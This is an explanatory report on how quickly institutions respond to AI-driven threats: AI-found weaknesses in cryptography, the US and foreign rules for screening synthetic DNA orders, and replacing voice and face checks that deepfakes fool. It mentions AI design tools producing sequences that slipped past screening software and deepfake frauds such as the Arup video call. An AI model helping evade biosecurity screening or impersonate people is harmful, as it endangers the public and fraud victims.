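In 2005 Chinese cryptographers showed that finding a SHA-1 collision would take much less work than its designers had intended. Browser makers did not announce firm plans to reject SHA-1 certificates until 2014. Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting them in early 2017, and researchers published the first SHA-1 collision that February.

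The public web took about 12 years from the first serious warning to stop using SHA-1. Less than three of those years came after the browser makers set a deadline, which suggests that most of the delay came from a lack of urgency. Website owners changed their certificates once they knew that visitors would see a warning page. They finished at about the time the attack became possible in practice, though it then required so much computing that few criminals could have afforded it. SHA-1 lasted much longer elsewhere. In 2022 NIST gave federal agencies until the end of 2030, 25 years after the warning, to stop using it.

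A smaller, older case also took years. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, recounts that in March 1999 the Netscape browser shipped with two certificates from a Canadian company whose RSA keys were only 512 bits long. Later that year, somebody factored a different 512-bit number. Netscape didn't remove the certificates until 2002, although it only had to delete them from a list in its own browser.

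Neither precedent can be used directly to forecast the post-quantum migration. Replacing a hash function or deleting a certificate is simpler than replacing key establishment and signatures everywhere, since the new keys and signatures are larger and some old devices have no room for them. But organisations have been preparing for quantum computers for years, and the SHA-1 case shows how much faster people move when somebody can impose a deadline.

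### What AI weakened in 2026

The first notable result was a faster attack on HAWK, a signature method that was a candidate for a future US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The researcher who supervised the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and gave mostly practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

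The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that no one had exploited. For a small version of HAWK that its designers offered as a challenge, the symmetry cut the expected work of recovering the secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The full-sized versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key length would restore the intended security but remove HAWK's main advantage, its efficiency. Its designers withdrew it the next day (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

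HAWK was not in use, so nobody had to replace it, and the attack does not carry over to the lattice methods that NIST has standardised. Human experts had found worse flaws in earlier candidates, one of which a laptop could break in an hour. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, argues that AI became good at this work at almost the best possible time, because the world was still choosing and installing new methods. When a flaw is found in a candidate, its designers lose some years of work, but nobody has to migrate, as everyone would if the method were already deployed.

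In September AI helped to break an RSA key of record length. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors of an 896-bit number that had been a public challenge. Weis, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). According to Eisele, the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The previous record, of 862 bits, had been set 16 days earlier and also involved an AI agent.

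Websites now use RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits, which are much harder to break than their length suggests. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit key offers 74 bits of security, meaning that breaking it takes about as much work as trying every possible 74-bit key. Each extra bit of security doubles the work. The standard formula gives about 75 bits for the 896-bit number, 80 for a 1,024-bit key and 110 for a 2,048-bit key. Scaling up from 30 GPU-years for the 896-bit number gives roughly 1,000 GPU-years for a 1,024-bit key, or five weeks in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, and about a trillion GPU-years for a 2,048-bit key. These figures are rough, partly because the last stage of the calculation is hard to divide among many machines, but they show why the September record threatens only short keys.

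Attacks on those short keys improved in the autumn. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a technique that is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of longer ones in some uses. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents had made such forgeries cheaper and found a cheaper way to factor the keys. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure. The public web stopped using 1,024-bit keys over a decade ago, long before these attacks, but any old device that still relies on one lacks that protection.

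### The warnings of December 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. The CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than attacks already known. The attack matters because it implies that security against quantum computers would grow more slowly with key length than cryptographers had believed. The group recommends continuing the migration, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that their owners can replace a method quickly. It expects the attack to improve, but whether the attack will ever become practical is unknown.

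Two days later the NSA and other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The agencies named no method and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies say the problem is in the mathematics itself, is unrelated to the lattice papers and does not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

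Outsiders have tried to work out which method is at risk. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda, who infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that an ordinary computer could run the attack. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, was briefed on the findings and tells people to assume that RSA is affected too. Valsorda's reading fits the guidance better, because the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to the new methods, and it would be unlikely to do so if it thought RSA was failing. But Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA has not described any of the flagged methods as broken, and that none of them had approval for national security systems.

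If Valsorda is right, the discovery affects far more systems than HAWK or short RSA keys, since 256-bit curves protect much of the internet. Governments set their 2030 to 2035 deadlines on the assumption that attackers would need a quantum computer, but this attack would run on ordinary computers and could come as soon as somebody else finds the same mathematics.

Migration deadlines are already getting earlier. On 3 December, NIST (2026) told organisations to accelerate "aggressively", starting with their most critical systems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST will soon publish earlier dates for retiring the old methods. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own migrations several years from now, but have moved their targets to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. If they succeed, most of the time in their original plans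 was a matter of priority, as most of the 12 years had been with SHA-1.

Both companies have money, skilled staff and control over most of their own software, so their pace is a poor guide to what a water utility can do. Soghoian worries that alarm will produce an effort like the one to fix the year-2000 date problem, but without the years of planning and testing. Hurried changes can take down important systems. A company can usually reverse a mistake on its website in minutes, but a utility that cuts off its own pumps may have to send an engineer to each one.

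## How long does it take to get DNA sellers to screen their orders?

Screening software already exists, and some of it is free, so a DNA seller can start screening its orders without waiting for an outage or replacing any equipment. But a US advisory board recommended in December 2006 that federally funded researchers should have to buy from sellers that screen, and that requirement will not be fully in force until October 2027. Most of those 21 years went on deciding whether to require screening. American sellers whose customers are all privately funded still have no deadline to start screening.

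### What a seller checks

Researchers who need a gene usually order it from a company. They send the sequence, a string of letters standing for the building blocks of DNA (nucleotides), and the company makes the molecule and posts it. A seller that screens its orders uses software to compare each one with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks who the customer is, for example by looking up their employer and publications and checking sanctions lists.

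Suppose a vaccine laboratory orders part of a gene from a regulated virus. The software flags the order, an employee confirms that the laboratory exists and works on that virus, and the seller ships the DNA. If the same order comes from somebody who can't explain what it is for, the seller should refuse it and may report it to the FBI.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) argues for concentrating on these orders. Staff of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, wrote the essay, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published it. Sentinel Bio's staff and their research partners compared more than 200 points at which somebody could try to stop a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Nearly every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires it. A seller can also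 learn far more about a buyer's purpose from an order for DNA than from an order for pipettes. Only about 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, because it is hard to make without errors.

Price no longer stops many people from buying enough synthetic DNA to build a virus. Building the poliovirus from synthetic DNA cost scientists $300,000 in 2002, and IFP puts the equivalent material today at under $1,000.

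Screening DNA orders doesn't stop people from getting pathogens in other ways. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls it only one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, according to a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by the journal *Science* (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

### Voluntary screening, 2001 to 2023

Sellers began screening before any government asked them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how one American company agreed to try screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a short piece of smallpox DNA, which was delivered to a house in London. That summer seven companies formed a group to agree on common practices, but it relied on volunteers and eventually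 became inactive.

Cost was already a problem in 2009, when two of the largest sellers proposed a faster, cheaper system that would check orders automatically against a fixed list, with no human review. Critics said it would be weaker than the screening many companies already did, and its backers dropped it within about two months. That November, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to screen every order, have an expert look at any match, and keep records for eight years.

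The government moved more slowly. After the advisory board's report, officials from several agencies formed a working group in June 2007. They chose voluntary guidance over a law, partly because guidance is easier to update as the science changes and needs no regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft in November 2009 and the final text in October 2010. The process took 40 months, including two for public comment.

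The guidance proved hard to update. HHS had promised regular reviews, but the first serious attempt came in 2018, when the White House started a review that soon lapsed. HHS began again in August 2020 with a public consultation. The new guidance, HHS (2023), came out 13 years after the old one and was still voluntary.

Some of this delay had a technical cause. Sellers need to know what to look for, and in 2010 the US National Academies concluded that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether it would be dangerous. The government therefore told sellers to look for organisms that were already regulated. According to IFP, no government had published a detailed enough standard for which sequences to flag as of June 2026. Since 2024, an industry group has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, which a regulator could use as a starting point.

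How well voluntary screening worked depends on which sellers one counts. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 study that found widespread compliance with the American guidance. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major sellers commonly screened, while smaller ones were inconsistent. Worldwide, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that only 69 of more than 700 known sellers have screening that outsiders can identify from public information. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and the figure counts small and large companies equally. But the number of sellers may matter more than their size to an attacker who can choose where to buy.

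Sellers that say they screen don't always do it well. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a made-up organisation with no laboratory ordered material that should have prompted questions, and 36 of 38 sellers shipped it. Experts disagreed about the test's method, but IFP says that several unpublished studies, including one its writers worked on, also found screening across the industry inadequate.

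Voluntary screening stalled because sellers pay for it and everyone else gets the benefit. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so sellers that skip screening have so far lost nothing by it. Checking the sequence is cheap, but sellers have usually had to pay someone to check the customer, which AI may change. As the price of DNA falls, that labour takes up more of the seller's margin, and competitors that skip these checks can charge less.

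### The 2024 framework and the order that replaced it

The White House published the first American requirement, its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, in April 2024. Researchers with federal money would have to buy from sellers that screened their orders. The framework didn't regulate sellers directly, but universities are such large customers that most sellers would want to qualify.

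According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, sellers were due to start checking sequences of 200 nucleotides or more on 26 April 2025, and sequences of 50 or more on 13 October 2026. They could choose their own software (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025) and only had to declare that they complied.

Nine days after the first of those dates, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research that gave the White House science office 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, and in the meantime sellers and universities did not know what the new rules would be.

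The 90 days became 18 months mainly because people were slow to finish writing the policy. None of the extra 15 months was a required wait, since conditions on federal grants do not have to go through the comment and review periods of an ordinary regulation. Writing the policy did take work, and Mehta and Hopkins note that cuts to staff and budgets had stalled biosecurity policy at HHS.

### What the November 2026 policy requires

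The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also known as NSTM-6, works through federal research money, like the 2024 framework. The main difference is that somebody now checks whether the screening works, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation.

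Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier has to send orders of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will run its own tests on screeners and suppliers to see whether they catch the orders they should.

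The policy applies the same rule to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, where no seller sees the order. New machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The 2024 framework covered only the sale of these machines.

An institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives the university a strong reason to control what its staff buy.

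The requirements come in by stages over 340 days, so the last of them should apply from about 11 October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), a guide for research institutions, sets out who does what, and most of the tasks depend on an earlier one:

1. NIST writes standards for screening and tests the screeners against them.
2. Sellers connect their ordering systems to a verified screener and bring their customer checks and records up to standard.
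3. HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, publishes a list of Adherent Suppliers.
4. Universities and other funded institutions stop buying from anyone else.

If NIST is late, either everyone who acts after it has less time or the final date moves. This could well happen, because NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted by 王, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but says that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

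The replacement also delayed the stricter sequence check. The 2024 plan would have required sellers to federally funded researchers to check sequences of 50 nucleotides from 13 October 2026. The new policy gives them almost exactly a year longer. The delay may still be worthwhile, because a verified check that starts in 2027 could easily stop more orders than an unverified one that started in 2026. The old framework accepted a seller's own word, which the tests suggest was often unreliable.

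### Buyers and machines that the policy leaves out

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy DNA from any seller. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The executive order of May 2025 called for a way to cover that research too. NSTM-6 says only that agencies should implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, and has no means of enforcing this.

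A seller with both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing requires it to. A seller with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. This is a serious gap because somebody planning an attack is unlikely to seek a federal grant, so the policy helps against them only if sellers apply the same checks to customers without federal funding.

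Benchtop machines already in laboratories are also exempt. 王 reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins, but does not require it. Like the old industrial controllers, these machines will disappear only as their owners replace them. IFP says there are not many of them yet, and argues that working with manufacturers now is far easier than changing thousands of machines later. It also says nobody anywhere works full-time on securing them.

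Sellers have now seen this president change the previous policy, and a later president can change the current one just as easily. A company deciding whether to spend money on screening has to consider that the policy could change again before the investment pays off.

### Laws for the rest of the market

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would go further. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill in January 2026, and Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. Large American sellers support a law covering the whole market because it would also bind their cheaper competitors. Technology executives and scientists called for such a law in a 2026 open letter.

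Despite this support, neither bill has become law. Unless Congress passes one in December, both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills, get the result passed early in the new Congress, and give the Department of Commerce one year from enactment to issue binding rules. If the merged bill became law in March 2027, the rules would be due in March 2028, and sellers would then probably get some time to comply.

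That is the optimistic case. The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no final rule in November 2026. At that pace, a DNA screening law passed in 2027 would not produce binding rules until 2031 or later. But screening rules should be quicker to write, because NIST will already have standards and tested screeners if NSTM-6 goes to plan.

Other governments are at different stages, and none of the foreign measures in the table yet forces sellers to screen.

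| Place | Measure | Whom it covers | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Issued; full force in October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | The private market as well | Before Congress |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
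| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Sellers and users, voluntarily | Published |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Sellers | Stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national screening policy | – | Some large sellers follow the industry consortium's protocol |

The European proposal has the strongest penalties, up to 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue, and would have member states audit sellers. The British government named mandatory screening as a priority in 2025. IFP cites a study estimating that every £1 spent on screening in the UK would prevent £3.50 in damage from pandemics. Such an estimate depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of an engineered pandemic.

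American rules can affect foreign companies that want American customers. US buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins think that domestic rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. IFP spoke to a German seller, for example, that had started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. One seller is weak evidence, and a company that sells only within its own country would not have this reason to improve its screening.

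### How many sellers have to screen?

Zakaria and colleagues largely accept the argument that one seller that doesn't screen makes the other sellers' screening useless. They write that risk "remains anchored to the least stringent nodes". On that reasoning, screening protects nobody until almost every seller in the world does it, which could take decades.

IFP thinks this is wrong. In 2025 it worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model somebody trying to buy dangerous DNA. Before ordering anything, the buyer may lose their nerve or attract police attention. If they do order, they get the material when the seller doesn't screen, whether they knew that or chose it by chance, or when the seller's screening fails. A seller that catches the order may report the buyer. A buyer who is refused, but neither caught nor discouraged, can try again.

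In this model, screening gives little protection while only a few sellers do it. Going from 10% of sellers to 20% makes almost no difference, because a persistent buyer will soon find one that doesn't screen. Protection improves quickly once more than 50% to 60% of sellers screen. IFP's target for 2030 is that more than 80% of sellers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of sellers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. IFP says there is nothing special about 80%, and that 75% would already be much better than 30%.

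A simplified version of the model shows where the curve comes from. Let *c* be the share of sellers that screen, *e* the share of dangerous orders that their screening catches, and *s* the chance that a refusal ends the attempt, because the buyer gives up or the police step in. Assume that the buyer chooses sellers at random. Each order then fails with probability *ce*, and after a failure the buyer tries again with probability 1 − *s*. Adding up all the possible attempts gives

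*Chance of stopping the buyer = ces ÷ (1 − ce(1 − s))*

The table uses invented values, with screening that catches 90% of dangerous orders.

| Share of sellers that screen | Chance of stopping the buyer if one refusal in ten ends the attempt | Chance if half of refusals do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 40% | 5% | 22% |
| 60% | 11% | 37% |
| 80% | 20% | 56% |
| 100% | 47% | 82% |

Each additional group of sellers that screens orders adds more protection than the one before. If half of refusals end the attempt, raising coverage from 20% to 40% adds 12 percentage points of protection, and raising it from 60% to 80% adds 19. In this simple model, the gains grow gradually, with no sudden change at 50% or 60% coverage. The faster rise in the full model probably comes from deterrence, which the simple model leaves out. If more screening also persuades more people not to try, the two effects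 compound.

The two views differ mainly over *s*. The weakest-link view holds if refusals never end an attempt, because the buyer can keep ordering until something gets through. The formula then gives zero protection at any level of coverage. The view also holds if the buyer knows which sellers don't screen, since it then doesn't matter how many others do. IFP's more hopeful result requires buyers who can't tell which sellers screen and who run a real risk with each order.

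Its main evidence that this can work comes from car theft. LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. In American cities that introduced it, thefts fell sharply even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. The comparison supports the general idea but makes DNA screening look better than it is, because police could follow LoJack's signal to the thief, whereas a refused DNA order doesn't lead them to anyone unless the seller reports it and somebody investigates. Reporting still needs work. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an update from Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say they want to develop ways of passing warnings to law enforcement, which they consider increasingly crucial.

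NSTM-6 may make it easier to tell which sellers screen their orders. IFP warned in June against publishing lists of sellers that screen, but CITI Program confirms that HHS will publish one. The policy probably couldn't work without a list, because universities have to know where they are allowed to buy. An unlisted seller may still screen, so the list removes only some of the uncertainty. A law covering every American seller would mostly solve this problem, because the list would no longer distinguish between American sellers.

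The full model's probabilities that such buyers give up or get caught must be largely expert judgement, because there are no known attacks using synthetic DNA to base them on. IFP describes the steps and offers the model on request, but the essay does not give the probabilities. The published curve covers only gene-length DNA ordered by post. Its general shape seems sound, since any model with repeated attempts will produce something like it, but the 50% to 60% figure is much less certain.

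The 80% target would be hard to reach because of where the sellers are. About 25% of companies selling gene-length DNA are in the United States, 11% in the EU and 33% in China. If only the American and EU sellers screened, coverage would be 36%, well below the level needed for much benefit in the model. If every seller outside China screened, coverage would be 67%, and reaching 80% would also require about two-fifths of the Chinese sellers to screen. Some of the largest Chinese sellers say they already do, but China has no national screening requirement.

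So meeting the 2030 target probably requires an American law in 2027 with its rules issued on time, a European law that applies to sellers soon after adoption, and substantial voluntary or mandatory screening in China. Because the curve gets steeper, a year's delay in Chinese screening could reduce protection more than a year's delay in the American law. For the same reason, if attackers get much better AI help with biology in 2027, years of voluntary progress will have added rather little protection.

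### Why screening has to keep changing

A seller that meets today's standard may not be screening well enough in two years. AI can design biological sequences that look less like the known ones in a database. Laboratories are also getting better at assembling long sequences from short pieces, so sellers have to check shorter pieces, which carry less information about their purpose.

Defenders have so far kept up with AI design tools. When researchers found that these tools could get past screening software, developers updated the software, and IFP said in June that this kind of evasion was not the most urgent problem. Other developers are working on software that predicts what a sequence does instead of only looking for a match. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes an experimental watermark that Google DeepMind has built for AI-designed proteins. The watermark could help sellers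 recognise where a design came from, but only if the AI tool that made the design adds it.

Short pieces are harder to cover because other companies sell them, and there are up to five times as many of these companies as makers of gene-length DNA. Suppose 160 of 200 relevant sellers (80%) screen their orders. If better assembly methods raise the number of relevant sellers to 1,000, and none of the added sellers screens, coverage falls to 16% even though the original 160 still screen.

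By November, Sentinel Bio had become less confident. Monrad and colleagues write that technical advances over the previous six months required them to change their strategy. They say that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, and that because of AI agents, many current screening methods may be inadequate without further updates. They still expect screening to work, but say it could become "less robust than we previously hoped", in which case they would give it a lower priority. Sentinel Bio has funded screening tools and campaigned for a mandate, which makes this admission notable. It came one day after the White House published NSTM-6.

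Software developers can respond to such changes in weeks or months, but governments have taken much longer to change the requirements. The 2010 guidance set 200 nucleotides as the shortest dangerous sequence that sellers should be able to detect. When HHS consulted the public in 2020, there was already broad agreement on reducing that to between 40 and 50, but the federal requirement to check down to 50 takes full effect in October 2027. NSTM-6 should shorten this kind of delay by letting NIST maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them. The policy itself comes up for review at least every four years. NTI wants any rules under a new law reviewed every two years, but Sentinel Bio's assessment changed in five months.

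## How long does it take to replace identity checks that deepfakes can fool?

Governments took years to decide what DNA sellers must do, but a bank that no longer trusts voices as proof of identity can stop accepting them within weeks. The strongest replacements for voice checks take longer because they depend on phones, government documents and habits that no single bank controls.

### Checks that depend on a face or a voice

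Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice over the telephone. Software turns a recording of the customer's voice into a set of measurements, called a voiceprint, and compares later calls with it. In February 2023 a journalist at the news site Vice used an AI copy of their own voice to pass this check at Lloyds, a British bank. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints. Two years is enough time to switch off a voice check, so those institutions had either decided that the convenience was worth the risk or not yet made a decision.

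To open a bank account remotely, a customer usually photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or a short video. Software checks that the document looks genuine, compares its photograph with the customer's face, and looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. AI can now imitate both the face and the document. An attacker may also feed a fake video into the bank's app in place of the camera's picture, which NIST calls an injection attack.

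Many companies also approve payments because the person asking looks or sounds like the boss. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes.

### How often people and software spot a fake

People still notice most cloned voices, but they now reject many real ones too. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) analysed an online game in which 1,768 people listened to English clips and called each one real or fake. About half the clips were real, and the rest came from 138 speech systems. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real voices. In a 2021 version with 472 players and 13 older systems, they correctly identified 73% of each. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of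 all recordings. That is plausible, but the two versions did not use the same recordings, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy.

Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are among the easiest for criminals to get. The game showed difficult fakes more often than easy ones, which lowers the scores. But players also learned the right answer after every clip, which they wouldn't on a real telephone call.

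An employee who gets a call from the boss has to judge whether the voice is really the boss's, and voice clones usually pass that test. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time.

People find it harder to spot fakes from the newest video generators than older fakes. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed muted five-second clips of one person speaking to about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, compared with 70% and 75% of the fakes in two collections made with earlier techniques.

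The volunteers were better at spotting fakes than Shykula and colleagues suggest when they call the result barely above chance. The volunteers caught 52.6% of the fakes but called only 24% of the real clips fake. If they had been unable to tell the difference, the two rates would have been about the same. They could not tell real footage from the clips made by one generator, which starts from a still image of the real person, and caught only 25.2% of those clips.

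People scored higher in tests with other fakes. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) recognised 72% of deepfake videos, and they were just as confident when judging fakes as real videos. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people were asked whether the speaker in a video was the person named, and they answered correctly for 73% of the fakes.

Detection software does well on the kinds of fake it was trained on, but less well on newer ones. Müller and Choong's voice detector was right 94.5% of the time, but only about 84% on two of the newer types of speech system. Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors, using a score on which 100 means a detector always rates fakes as more suspicious than real clips and 50 is no better than guessing. The detectors scored between 76 and 94 on one of the earlier collections and between 44 and 70 on the new clips.

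All nine detectors had been trained on an old set of altered faces. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best one on clips from one new generator, it scored at least 93 on three commercial generators that weren't in its training data. Retraining it on either of two other generators gave little or no overall improvement. So detectors can catch up, but their developers have to keep collecting new fakes and can't be sure beforehand which ones will help.

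When fakes are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 10,000 people phone a bank and ten of them use cloned voices. Staff who judge as well as Müller and Choong's players will stop seven of the ten and wrongly challenge almost 3,600 real customers. A detector that is right 94.5% of the time about both real and cloned voices will stop nine and wrongly challenge about 550. The bank therefore needs a second check that doesn't depend on how the caller sounds. Once it has that check, it may as well use it for every large payment.

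### How much money people lose

The best official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams make up $632 million of that. In these scams, criminals use AI to write to thousands of people at once or to fake a celebrity's endorsement. The victims usually send the money themselves, so a better identity check at their bank would not stop most of these losses.

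Three smaller categories relate more closely to the checks described above. Businesses lost over $30 million to AI-assisted messages and calls that appeared to come from executives or other officials. Employment scams, some of them involving faked voices in job interviews, cost almost $13 million. Calls that imitated a relative in trouble cost over $5 million. Together these losses come to about $48 million, or 5% of the total, and some of them involved only AI-written text.

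The true cost of deepfakes could be much higher, because a victim who never notices the fake won't mention AI. Investment scams cost over $8 billion in all, and victims linked only part of that to AI. The FBI infers from this gap that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, but the gap could equally mean that most of these scams didn't need AI. The figures can't show a trend either, because the AI category in the FBI's comparison of losses among people over 60 begins in 2025.

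The average loss across the 135 complaints about fake executives was about $224,000, so even a slow and slightly annoying check is worth having.

### Calling back

The quickest replacement is a call-back rule. An employee who gets a call with an unexpected request for money hangs up and rings the supposed caller on a number already on file, so it no longer matters how convincing the caller was. A finance department can write the rule in an afternoon and train its staff in a few weeks. A call to the real finance chief would probably have exposed the Arup fraud.

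The rule fails if staff skip it when a senior person sounds impatient, so it has to apply to the chief executive too. It also fails if a criminal has changed the phone number on file or taken over the real one. Families can do something similar by agreeing on a secret word, which the FBI has recommended since 2024.

Companies can also hold large payments for a few hours, since stolen money is much easier to recover before thieves transfer it again. In 2025 the FBI and banks froze 58% of the $1.16 billion in attempted thefts that the FBI's recovery team handled.

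Call-backs work when an organisation already knows the person and has their number. They don't help a bank verify a new customer, and ringing every existing customer who wants to check a balance would be far too expensive.

### Passkeys and lost phones

A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key held on the customer's phone or computer. During set-up, the device creates two linked keys, keeps the private one and gives the bank the public one. Each time the customer signs in, the bank sends the device a random number. The customer unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The bank then checks the signature with the public key.

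With a passkey, the face scan stays on the device, so sending the bank a fake video achieves nothing. The passkey works only with the genuine website, and someone who breaks into the bank's systems doesn't get the private key, as Muncaster explains in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (2026).

Passkeys date from 2022, according to *Passkey champions to develop certification profile as focus turns to digital credentials* by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys. *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), the alliance's survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries, found that 75% had set up at least one. But the survey covered only people who regularly sign in to online services, and the 75% includes people who have one passkey and use passwords for all their other accounts.

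Actual sign-ins are a better measure of passkey adoption. At the companies in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025), 93% of accounts could use a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one. Muncaster reports that among customers of the password manager Dashlane, passkeys accounted for 28% of sign-ins at Google, 18% at PayPal and 8% at eBay in the year to June 2026.

Equipment is therefore no longer holding back passkeys at these companies. Most people who could use one haven't set it up, and this is only partly because they don't know about passkeys. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the security companies Yubico and Okta, in which 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys but 43% still signed in to work with passwords.

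A company can end this delay by setting a deadline, but few have. LY Corporation is an exception, and will require passkeys for Yahoo Japan users from spring 2027. If a company makes passkeys optional and still accepts a password or a texted code, attackers can get in the same way as before.

Lost phones are a harder problem, although many passkeys are backed up to an Apple or Google account and so survive the loss of one device. When a customer loses access to all their devices and backups, companies often verify their identity with a selfie or a telephone call instead. An attacker who can fake the selfie could register a new passkey and lock the real customer out.

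Biometric Update's *With passkey sign-in secured, FIDO Alliance looks to frontier of digital credentials* reports that Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, sees clear successes in sign-in but treats account recovery as a separate stage. A bank can make recovery safer by requiring a branch visit, or by waiting a few days and sending a warning to the old phone. Both annoy people who have just lost their phone, and a bank with no branches has only the second option.

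### The EU identity wallet

A passkey shows that the same customer has come back, but not who that customer is. For opening an account, the main replacement is a digital identity wallet. A government, or a company it has authorised, checks a person's identity and puts a signed record in an app on their phone. When a bank asks for identification, the user approves the request, and the bank checks the issuer's signature instead of judging a face. The wallet is only as reliable as the original check. If a government issued wallets after checking only a selfie, one successful deepfake could give an attacker a wallet that works at every bank that accepts it.

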